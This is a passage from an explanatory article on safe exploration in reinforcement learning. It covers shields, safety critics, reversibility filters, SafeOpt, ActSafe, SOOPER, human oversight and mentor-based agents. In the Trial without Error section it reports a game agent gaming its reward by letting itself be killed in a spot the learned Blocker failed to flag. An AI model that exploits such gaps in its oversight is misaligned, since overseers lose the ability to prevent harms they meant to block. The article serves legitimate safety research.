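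The calculation works backwards from the drop and assumes the worst slide every time. From row 1, the robot's best move takes it to row 2, and a two-row slide then carries it over the edge, so row 1 is dangerous. From row 2, the best move leads to row 3 and a slide back to row 1, so row 2 is dangerous too. From row 3, the robot can move to row 4 and will slide back no further than row 3. It can repeat this forever, so the calculation stops there. Rows 3 to 5 are the safe set, and the shield allows only actions that can't take the robot out of it.

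| Robot's row | Away from the stairs | Sideways | Towards the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 3 | allowed | blocked | blocked |

The shield blocks a sideways move in row 3, even though that move can't itself send the robot over the edge, because the robot might slide to row 2 and then be unable to avoid going over. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank. Water can flow in at 2 litres a second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore won't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

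If the model includes everything that could happen, the robot obeys the rule from its first step of training. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead the robot to break the rule.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

One kind of shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. In row 4, the robot would choose between moving away and moving sideways. The other action isn't available to the learning algorithm. An algorithm that is sure to find the best policy in an ordinary MDP will still find the best one that the shield allows, provided the shield doesn't change over time.

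Another kind of shield lets the agent choose first and corrects the choice if necessary. This is easier to add to an existing agent, but the agent may credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose the robot chooses to move towards the stairs, the shield moves it away instead, and the robot receives a reward. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out.

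Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat an unsafe action that the agent proposed and the shield replaced. If the agent is punished for the proposal, it can learn that the action is unsafe without ever trying it, but it isn't guaranteed to stop proposing it. If the proposal earns the same reward as the replacement, the agent may come to depend on the shield. It could keep proposing to walk off the edge, because the shield always substitutes a safe move. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

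Experiments have produced mixed results on whether penalizing an agent when the filter overrides its choice helps it learn. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, the only shielded agent to find the best path ranked three actions in order of preference and received no penalty when the shield overrode it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty for triggering the safety check improved training on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor drone.

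A count-based curiosity bonus makes the choice harder. If the count goes up only when the robot carries out an action, the bonus for a blocked step towards the stairs never fades, and an agent that plans to earn the bonus may keep proposing that step. If the count goes up with every proposal, the bonus fades even though the robot has learned nothing about the step. Giving the agent a list of allowed actions avoids both problems.

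Shields can also speed up learning. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while another drone tried to hit it. The shield handled the hardest part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The shielded agent never crashed and learned in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learned to cross a grid with lava reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

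### Shields that allow some risk

Probabilistic shields allow an action if the chance of an accident within some number of steps stays below a limit, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. A stricter rule that blocked any action with a chance of an accident could block nearly every action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) offers strict guarantees for a probabilistic shield when the dynamics that matter for safety are known.

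In a second test by Koenighofer and colleagues, wind could blow the drone into a building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and collected more reward than without a shield. With a limit of zero, it had to fly all the way around the building.

These shields usually assess each step without counting the risks the agent has already taken. If a shortcut carries a 5% risk of an accident and the limit is 5%, the shield will allow the robot to take it every time. Over 20 trips, the robot has a 64% chance of at least one accident.

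A shield can also miss a danger that lies too far ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, while the other gave a higher reward but carried a risk at every step. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road, and its final policy had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and had no accidents, but it received only about half as much reward.

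### Learned critics and backup policies

Often there is no model of the environment from which to build a shield. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes an agent that builds the model from records of its own exploration, so it starts without that protection. Another option is a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. When the estimate is too high, a backup policy takes over. SOOPER, covered in the next section, also has a rule for falling back on a cautious policy, and a later section covers people who block actions by hand.

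Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained a classifier to recognize when an agent was within two steps of a possible collision. The agent first practised in a small grid where collisions did no harm. It then learned to reach a goal in three larger grids, each with a moving obstacle. Whenever the classifier flagged a possible collision, a hand-written policy moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or kept it still.

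In the hardest grid, this reduced the share of training episodes that ended in a collision from 28.7% to 6.2% with one learning algorithm, and from 17.0% to 1.1% with another. The agents also reached the goal more often. But 6.2% of 2,000 episodes is about 124 collisions, and the researchers say the method may not be advisable for highly sensitive uses such as medicine.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, kept the explorer and the safety policy entirely separate. They first trained the safety policy in a simulator that could start it from any situation, then froze it and trained the explorer to reach goals scattered around the environment. One task was to move a cart to a chosen position without dropping the pole balanced on it, and the other was to fly a drone to a chosen point. Doing nothing soon leads to failure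 in both tasks, so the agent can't stop when it gets into trouble.

A critic estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the system back to a calm state. The estimate is the average of the worst 10% of the critic's predictions. In the main version of the cart task, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps, or when the critics predict that the system will come too close to failure. The explorer regains control once the estimate for its own action falls below 30 steps.

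The safe explorer made at most 27 mistakes per run during 500,000 steps of exploration with the cart. With the drone, it made at most 7 in a million steps, and none in some runs. An ordinary goal-seeking agent made far more. But with the cart, the safe explorer reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. It mostly missed goals near the ends of the track, where the safety policy tended to hold it back. With the drone, it reached almost as many goals as the ordinary agent, though results varied more between runs.

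The switching thresholds determined how much the agent could explore. When the researchers set both to 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. When they set both to 70, it reached more goals but made many more mistakes.

These counts leave out any mistakes the safety policy made while learning in the simulator. The result also depended heavily on that training. With one of the four safety policies for the cart, the explorer made no mistakes in three runs, while with the worst it made more than 25 in a run.

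### Allowing only what the agent can undo

A filter can also block irreversible actions without anyone having to list the possible harms. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed limiting exploration to policies that keep the agent's probability of being able to return above a set minimum. Suppose the minimum is 95% and the robot estimates a 10% chance that the grey door will lock behind it. It has to stay out until it learns more about the lock, for example by watching somebody come back through.

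Nine years later, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to estimate reversibility from the order of events, and used its estimates for a filter as well as a penalty. The filter rejects any action whose estimate is too low and makes the agent draw another. The estimate is the probability that, in a run containing both states, the agent's current state comes after the state the action leads to. They proved that the chance of returning, under the policy that produced the data, is at most twice this number. If the estimate is 0.02, the agent has at most a 4% chance of getting back under that policy, but a high estimate doesn't prove that it can return.

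The data can also be misleading. If the robot always visits the mail room before the kitchen, the network may wrongly predict that the mail room can't be reached from the kitchen. The method therefore relies on the agent changing its behaviour over time and acting somewhat at random.

The filter worked well in small tests. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on grass, which turned brown permanently when stepped on. With the filter, the agent spoiled no grass during training, though it learned more slowly. In another, a policy that chose actions at random had to balance a pole for up to 50,000 steps. With the filter, it seemed able to keep the pole up indefinitely, whereas a trained deep Q-network managed at most 1,152 steps. In both tests, the filter's network had already learned about reversibility from the attempts of a random agent, which was free to make irreversible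 mistakes.

But designers sometimes want the agent to take an irreversible action. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, a box pushed against a wall is often stuck there for good, but some targets are against walls. Grinsztajn and colleagues used the penalty here instead of the filter, and their agent consistently solved all 1,000 levels. A strict filter could have made some levels impossible. It could also stop the delivery robot from handing over a parcel, since the robot can't take it back.

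Reversible actions can also do harm. The filter would let the robot unplug the lift every day and plug it in again ten minutes later, because everything the robot can observe returns to how it was. Passengers would still be trapped inside for those ten minutes.

### A wrong block may never be corrected

Every filter depends on a model, which can miss a danger or treat a harmless action as dangerous. If it misses a danger, the robot may have an accident, and the designers will find out. If it blocks a harmless action, the robot never collects the data that would correct the mistake, so the mistake can last, as it does when the robot avoids the passage behind the kitchen.

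Brorholt and colleagues studied a shield that improves as the agent gathers data. The agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are, so it keeps a range for each probability. Suppose the risk limit is 20% and the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A pessimistic shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it. The pessimistic shield can't distinguish an action that is known to be risky from one that the agent has hardly tried.

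The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new after the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept it from finding better routes in two of the five environments, though in some of the others the first route was already good enough.

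One of those two environments shows how a lack of data can hurt learning. The agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints around a gravity well, and later checkpoints were riskier. The table shows how the final policies performed.

| Shield | Average reward | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Built from the agent's own data | 8.27 | 3.9% |

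The two shields led to similar crash rates, but with the one that had to learn the probabilities, the agent earned less than half of the reward it could have earned.

Wrongly blocking an action doesn't always make the agent safer. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, it found an imperfect route early on. The pessimistic shield then kept it on that route because the alternatives were less familiar, even though one of them might have been safer.

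Random exceptions correct such mistakes slowly. Suppose the robot has four actions and the shield blocks one of them until there is 95% confidence that its risk is below 5%. That takes 59 trials without an accident. If the robot ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and then picks an action at random, it will try the blocked action about once in every 80 visits, so it needs about 4,700 visits. If the action is really dangerous, with a 30% risk, 59 trials would cause about 18 accidents, which is acceptable in a simulator but not at the top of a stairwell.

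*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a shield early in training and gradually lifting it as the agent's own policy becomes safe. But the agent has no experience of the actions the shield blocked. Unless it can learn their effects some other way, the shield only postpones its first attempt at them.

### Curiosity at the edge of the safe set

If the robot has mostly kept to the back of the landing, its count bonus will be highest in row 3, the last row before the polished tiles. The bonus then draws the robot to the edge of the safe set more than to anywhere else the shield allows.

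Now suppose the model is wrong by one row, and the tiles in row 3 are polished too. The robot makes the only move the shield allows there, away from the stairs, and slides back to row 2. It has left the safe set by making a permitted move, and no action is now sure to save it. A robot that only carried parcels along the back wall might never have encountered the error.

No experiment seems to have measured how much more often a curiosity bonus leads agents into errors like this. Brorholt and colleagues used an agent that explored at random, and they left a preference for under-explored states to future work.

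The closest evidence comes from the cart with the separate safety policy. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that all of its failures happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had come too late. Just before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, which suggests that the safety policy had little practice in that situation. The explorer had different aims from the safety policy and went to places that the safety policy had rarely visited in training. This explorer pursued randomly chosen goals, whereas an agent with a curiosity bonus would deliberately seek out unfamiliar places, which would probably make the problem worse.

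The researchers suggest using the critics' disagreement in two ways. In the simulator, where mistakes do no harm, it could serve as a curiosity bonus that sends the safety policy to situations it can't yet handle. During real exploration, it could trigger the switch to the safety policy earlier. This approach would help on the landing only if the simulator included the polished tiles in row 3.

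## Can an agent be eager to learn and cautious about harm at once?

The edge of the safe set is risky for a curious robot, but data gathered there can show that something just beyond it is also safe. One family of algorithms relies on this to combine optimism about what the agent can learn with pessimism about harm. The agent starts with a few policies that its designers know to be safe, gathers information only while following policies in the safe set, and uses that information to add more policies to the set.

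### Tuning a machine without breaking it

The approach comes from a simpler problem called safe Bayesian optimization, in which a program looks for the best settings of a machine without ever trying a harmful one. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and three colleagues introduced in 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that it needs some starting settings that are known to be safe and a limit L on how quickly the safety measure can change between settings. A new setting x joins the safe set if some setting x′ already in the set satisfies

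l(x′) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

Here h is the lowest acceptable value of the safety measure, and l(x′) is its lowest plausible value at x′, given the data. SafeOpt gets l from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones.

Suppose the delivery robot is choosing its cruising speed. When it brakes for a person, it must leave a gap of at least 10 cm. The designers know that 0.5 m/s is safe, and that each extra 0.1 m/s shrinks the gap by at most 5 cm. After some trials at 0.5 m/s, the robot estimates a gap of 40 cm, give or take 10 cm. The worst case is 30 cm, which is 20 cm more than required, so every speed up to 0.9 m/s must be safe.

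The robot could run more trials at 0.5 m/s, and if they narrowed the margin to 2 cm, the limit would rise to 1.06 m/s. But it can usually learn more from trials at 0.9 m/s. If the gap at that speed turns out to be 30 cm, give or take 5 cm, the limit rises to 1.2 m/s.

SafeOpt chooses its trials in roughly this way. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), an early application to drones, describes two groups of safe settings: those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. The algorithm tries whichever setting in these groups it is most uncertain about. Uncertainty therefore leads it to try settings inside the safe set but keeps it from trying those outside. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) enlarges the safe set first and then looks for the best setting.

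### Places the agent can get back from

A program can switch from one speed to any other, but a robot has to travel between places and could get trapped. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) therefore adds a return rule like Moldovan and Abbeel's. The agent must be able to enter a state from the area it has already certified and get back through certified states.

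Their agent also keeps a second, optimistic set of states that might be safe. It heads for certified states that are one action away from these candidates, and starts with the one whose safety it is least sure of. Once its uncertainty falls below a chosen level throughout the certified area, it turns to collecting reward. In tests on artificial grids and real terrain data from Mars, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the computing time, and never entered an unsafe one.

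The agent in these tests knew where each action would take it and had to learn only how safe and rewarding each place was. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies a similar return rule when actions have random outcomes.

### ActSafe

A robot in a new building often doesn't know what its actions will do. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for this case. The agent learns a model that gives, for every state s and action a, a predicted next state μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a), with one number per state coordinate. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within β × σ of the prediction everywhere and in every episode. A larger β widens these margins, and any dynamics that stay within them count as plausible.

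ActSafe uses the uncertainty in two ways. The intrinsic reward for a step is ‖σ(s, a)‖, the overall size of the uncertainty. This covers only epistemic uncertainty. To judge safety, the agent calculates the highest expected cost that a policy π could have under any plausible model:

P(π) = max J_c(π, f), over all plausible models f

A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

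P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget and D limits how much more the new policy could cost, given how far its actions differ from those of the old one. This is SafeOpt's rule with policies in place of settings. If the budget is 25 and a known policy has a worst-case cost of 18, the agent can admit policies that would add at most 7. If more data bring the worst case down to 12, it can admit policies that would add up to 13.

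In the first stage, the agent ignores the task. In each episode, it follows the safe policy that could pass through the most uncertainty under any plausible model. It plans with two models at once, using the most informative one to calculate the bonus and the most harmful one to calculate the cost. The new data shrink σ, which lowers the worst-case costs, so more policies qualify as safe, and these can collect data the agent couldn't get before. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves for a related method that the model keeps improving and the safe zone keeps growing until the two reach an equilibrium. ActSafe's first stage lasts for a fixed number of episodes, after which the agent maximizes the task reward within the safe set.

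As and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions hold, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They also proved that after enough episodes the agent's policy comes within ε of the best one that a given number of expansions could reach. The number of episodes needed could be very large. In their bound, doubling the length of an episode multiplies that number by at least 64, and halving ε multiplies it by at least four.

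With Gaussian processes, ActSafe behaved as the theorem predicts. It explored a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart for ten episodes each and incurred no safety cost. A version that used the model's best estimate instead of the worst case broke the limits, and so did OPAX, which seeks information without any safety constraint. ActSafe earned less reward afterwards than either.

Gaussian processes become too slow for large problems, so for robots that see through a camera the researchers trained several neural networks and used their disagreement as σ. They approximated the worst case by adding a multiple of this disagreement to the cost. They tested this version in Safety Gym with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. It broke the constraint far less than the other methods tested, including CPO, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. However, every agent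 could first collect data for 200,000 steps, 4% of its training, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. The researchers consider it impractical to keep an untrained network safe without prior knowledge of this kind.

### How an agent gets stuck in a small safe set

Many safe learning methods skip the first stage and maximize the task reward within whatever they currently consider safe. This can leave the agent stuck. Suppose the robot knows two safe routes, the east corridor, which pays 0.5 per trip, and the workshop corridor, which pays 0.3. A shortcut across the workshop would pay 0.8. Its true cost is 6, within a budget of 10, but the robot's worst-case estimate is

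6 + 8/√N

where N is the number of trips it has made along the workshop corridor, which has the same kind of floor. After one trip the estimate is 14, so the shortcut is off limits. A robot that only wants reward takes the east corridor every time, and N stays at 1 forever.

Optimism about rewards doesn't help, because the robot already knows the exact reward for both permitted routes. It doesn't know enough about the cost of the shortcut, and it can learn more only by taking the workshop corridor, the permitted route with the lower reward. Three more trips along the corridor would bring the shortcut's worst-case cost down to 10, which would let the robot use it. The robot would lose 0.6 in reward on those trips and make up the loss in two trips through the shortcut.

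As and colleagues tested this by removing the hints that normally guide Safety Gym robots towards their goals, which left three tasks with sparse rewards. ActSafe did substantially better in all three than a greedy agent that pursued only the task reward, and it broke the constraint just once. In another task, an agent had to swing a pole upright without moving its cart too far from the centre. Neither the greedy agent nor one that explored at random learned anything useful. An agent that added an uncertainty bonus to the task reward learned to collect some reward, though less than ActSafe.

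On the same task, ActSafe had surprisingly learned enough to do well after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. The researchers think this is because OPAX spent part of its time learning about unsafe states that were irrelevant to the task. A safety constraint can therefore speed up learning if it rules out states the agent doesn't need to know about, but it would slow learning if the most useful data lay outside the safe set.

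### SOOPER and its backup policy

During ActSafe's first stage, the agent may do its job very badly while it explores, and the theorem about its reward covers only the policy it ends up with. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) combine the two stages in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts from a cautious but mediocre backup policy, which designers can train in a simulator or from existing records.

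The agent plans its own policy inside its learned model, where each step earns

r + η‖σ‖

so uncertainty adds to the reward. In the real world, the agent checks each action before taking it. It estimates the future cost of taking that action and then handing over to the backup policy for good:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^k (c_k + λ‖σ_k‖) ]

Here the same uncertainty adds to the cost. The backup policy takes over at step t if

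cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a) ≥ d

Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 3, and its planned route goes through the workshop. Ignoring discounting, the model predicts a further cost of 4, and uncertainty adds 2. The total is 9, so the robot goes ahead. In a less familiar room, uncertainty might add 4 instead, making the total 11, and the backup policy would take over. If later data reduce that 4 to 1, the total falls to 8 and the robot can go in.

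As with a shield, a large bonus can't override this check, but the agent might keep proposing actions that trigger the backup policy. SOOPER discourages this by ending the imagined episode whenever the backup would take over and giving the agent a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup would earn from there. This gives the agent a reason to find routes that are better than the backup's and safe enough to finish. Without this feature, the agent's costs stayed high in the two tasks tested.

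Wendl and colleagues proved that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They also proved a limit on regret, measured against the best policy that respects the budget. Over N episodes it is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ is the most information the agent could gain from roughly N log N observations. If Γ hardly grows, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 multiplies the total regret by ten, so the average regret per episode falls to a tenth. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which is true of very smooth dynamics but not of all dynamics.

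No agent could have such a guarantee in the Heaven or Hell problem. SOOPER can have one because each episode starts over and its designers give it a policy that is already safe.

### From benchmarks to a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained backup policies in simulators whose physics was slightly wrong, then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics in five simulated tasks. In every task, SOOPER stayed within the budget and improved on its starting policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the budget.

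They then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyre obstacles, and its controller ran 60 times a second on delayed measurements. The backup policy came from a simulator. Collisions counted towards the constraint according to the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch counted for little. Over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of the starting policy and kept to the constraint throughout learning. This is evidence that the method can control damage on a real machine, though the car was in a bounded arena and its owners could repair the damage from hitting a tyre.

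The backup policy also helped the agent learn. In a simulated task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. An agent whose backup was a policy trained on the larger goal learned faster than one whose backup only braked. Agents that had to learn their own policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

The weight η still needs care. With too small a bonus, SOOPER didn't expand its safe region enough, and with too large a one it wasted time exploring. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the bonus by turning curiosity into a minimum requirement. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest task reward that also

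- passes through at least a set amount of uncertainty, and
- stays within a slightly reduced cost budget in every one of a set of sampled models.

If the agent already learns enough from the most rewarding policy, the first condition has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet that condition, the agent permanently stops exploring. In the pendulum task, this agent found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes. In five simulated tasks with neural networks, it stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER.

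Vignola and colleagues also tried their method on the race car, in three runs of 75 episodes. It improved on its starting policy and stayed within a budget that allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that averaged the models' cost estimates, instead of keeping each one within the budget, had higher costs during training. The average can look safe even when one model predicts a crash.

### What the guarantees assume

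All these methods need a safe starting policy. Vignola and colleagues note that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. If the starting policy is unsafe, it can cause harm in the first episode, and ActSafe may then accept other policies as safe because they resemble it.

SOOPER further requires that, from every state, its backup policy have an expected cost no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. This must hold even in states the backup would never enter by itself, and a curious agent is likely to visit some of them. The cart with the separate safety policy failed in such states.

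The uncertainty must also be calibrated. Suppose the robot's margin at 0.5 m/s should have been 25 cm instead of 10 cm. Its data would then justify speeds only up to 0.6 m/s, but the robot would already be testing 0.9 m/s. To set the margins correctly, the designers need an upper limit on the true function's "norm", a measure of how complicated the function is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that engineers have no known way to derive this limit from what they usually know about a system, and that an invalid limit leads to significant safety violations. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), a limit that is too low can lead to unsafe trials, while one that is too high makes the program overcautious and may stop it early.

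As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb to set the margins, which voids the safety guarantee. The rigorous margins available when SafeOpt appeared were often so wide that they could prevent exploration altogether. Fiedler and colleagues showed that newer, tighter margins can work, and proposed a variant whose safety doesn't depend on the norm.

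Neural networks make calibration even harder. Vignola and colleagues say their theorems don't cover the neural version of their method, which used only five networks, because nothing ensures that any of them is close to the truth. The successes on the race car therefore show that the approach can work without the conditions the proofs require, but don't confirm that those conditions hold.

A miscalibrated model is especially dangerous here because curiosity and caution depend on the same σ. If every network was trained only on flat floors, they may all predict that the floor continues past the top of the stairs. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the robot gets almost no bonus for going there and adds almost no safety margin to the cost. It could roll over the edge on an ordinary delivery.

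Even with the right margins, the safety guarantee requires smooth dynamics. The robot's speed limit relied on the gap shrinking by at most 5 cm for each extra 0.1 m/s. If the wheels suddenly lose their grip at 0.8 m/s, the robot can certify 0.9 m/s from perfectly accurate data and still hit someone. Designers could allow for faster changes by raising L, but the safe set would then grow more slowly, and no finite L covers a true jump. A stairwell is close to a true jump, since a few centimetres separate a harmless position from a fall. Fiedler and colleagues' variant and Murali and colleagues' method both still require knowing L in advance.

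Finally, ActSafe, SOOPER and the later method of Vignola and colleagues learn in episodes, with a reset after each one. The budget also renews with each episode, so a limit of 25 per episode permits an expected total of 25,000 over 1,000 episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work, as do Vignola and colleagues. Suppose the robot rolls into a cold store and the door locks behind it. Nobody gets hurt, so the robot has kept to its budget, but without a reset it is trapped. The return rule of Murali and colleagues would have kept it out, but only because their agent knows in advance where every action leads, including that the door locks.

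## When should an agent ask a person before trying something?

Staff could have told the robot that the cold store locks itself. People can pass on this kind of knowledge by watching the robot and blocking its dangerous actions, by judging plans it has only imagined, or by taking over the controls. The choice of method affects how much of a person's time the robot needs and who decides what to explore.

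### Blocking dangerous actions by hand

In *Trial without Error*, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would have been catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of training. Unlike the designers of the stairwell shield, the researchers didn't have to write down a safety rule or a model of the game.

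The experiments used catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents with oversight had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well, whereas agents without it had more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

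The Road Runner agent could earn more points by dying and repeating the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen until the Coyote killed it, and the Blocker didn't detect the danger there. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth.

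They also worked out how much human time the method needs:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophic attempt × 120 examples). The attempts were that frequent only because the agent was untrained. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophic actions, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. The researchers estimate that watching an agent explore Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year.

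Curiosity could reduce this burden. *Trial without Error* suggests using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that the person sees many attempted catastrophes early. But the more dangerous actions an agent proposes, the more chances the person has to miss one. If the person misses 1% of these actions, a robot that proposes 10 a day will have an accident about every ten days. If curiosity raises the number to 50 a day, the robot will have one about every two days.

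### Judging behaviour that the agent has only imagined

A person doesn't have to react in real time if the agent can show its plans in advance. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced a method for this, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A program first learns a model of the environment from existing records, then uses it to invent short sequences of behaviour. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program learns to predict these labels, and the agent uses the predictions to plan.

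The program looks for four kinds of sequence to show the user: those whose labels it is most uncertain about, those least like anything the user has labelled, those it predicts to be very good, and those it predicts to be very bad. Searching for the first two is similar to using curiosity bonuses, but the program does it only in imagined sequences, so it can explore dangerous states, such as the bottom of a stairwell, without causing damage.

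In one test, the agent trained far from a trap and then had to reach a goal from a starting point close to it. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that had asked the user only about their real behaviour had rarely been near the trap and failed 75% of the time. A program simulated the user in these tests. The model learned from records of random behaviour, which might itself reach unsafe states.

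In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used real people for both jobs. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay away from the edge, and then spent 10 hours rating imagined clips. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were the contractors' mistakes. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained without any recordings that contained falls was about as safe, so the method didn't need examples of falls to teach the agent to avoid the edge.

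With this method, the contractors explore instead of the agent. If nobody has opened the grey door, any room the model generates behind it is made up, and a person's judgement of that room may not apply to the real one.

### Mentee: curiosity decides when to ask

The person can also explore the unknown place while the agent watches. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* presents an agent called Mentee that works this way. At each step, Mentee either follows its own plan or lets a mentor choose the action. The probability that it hands over control rises with its curiosity, meaning the information it expects to gain by watching.

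The probability of handing over control is

Σ_m Σ_(k<m) [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, ηV(m, k) / m)

Here V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η sets how readily it asks. The fractions are the same caps that Inq uses for its expeditions. Counted once for each k, they add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. The formula includes forecasts from earlier steps so that a long handover that looked informative at the start has a chance of continuing to the end.

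Suppose η is 1 and only one-step handovers count. If the robot expects to gain 0.2 bits from watching the mentor, it hands over control with a probability of ½ × 0.2, or 10%. After it has watched enough that the expected gain is only 0.01 bits, the probability falls to 0.5%.

Mentee differs from Inq mainly in that it calculates what it would learn from the mentor's likely actions. Inq calculates what it could learn from the most informative plan available, so it is bound to press the red button eventually. If Mentee is sure that the mentor never presses the button, it expects to learn nothing about the button by handing over control, however much a press would reveal. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the mentor will press the button, the 0.08 bits from a press add only 0.008 bits to the forecast, which also includes whatever Mentee would learn about the mentor.

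Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved two theorems about Mentee, both of which hold with probability 1:

- The probability of handing over control goes to zero.
- Mentee's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that goes to zero.

Mentee's initial beliefs must include the real world and the mentor's real policy, and must leave a finite amount of information to gain. Mentee must also not grow ever more farsighted. The first theorem holds because the information to gain runs out, as it does for Inq. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately how well the mentor would do, so it would notice if its own plan were doing worse and change the plan.

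The agent Mentee did better than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling in the 10×10 grid of traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor. The mentor found sources of reward only by wandering into them, whereas Mentee could go back to them. But when Mentee handed over control, the mentor's random moves took it away from those sources, and it was slow to return.

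The researchers warn that Mentee may not be safe overall, even though its exploration is. When it isn't asking, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong about something it has never seen. Like the Bayes-optimal agent, it would press a button that it thought slightly more likely to lead to heaven than to hell.

Like asymptotic optimality, the second theorem concerns only how well the agent does from its current situation, so it would still hold if Mentee had already been damaged, for example by falling down the stairs.

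### An advisor who avoids every trap

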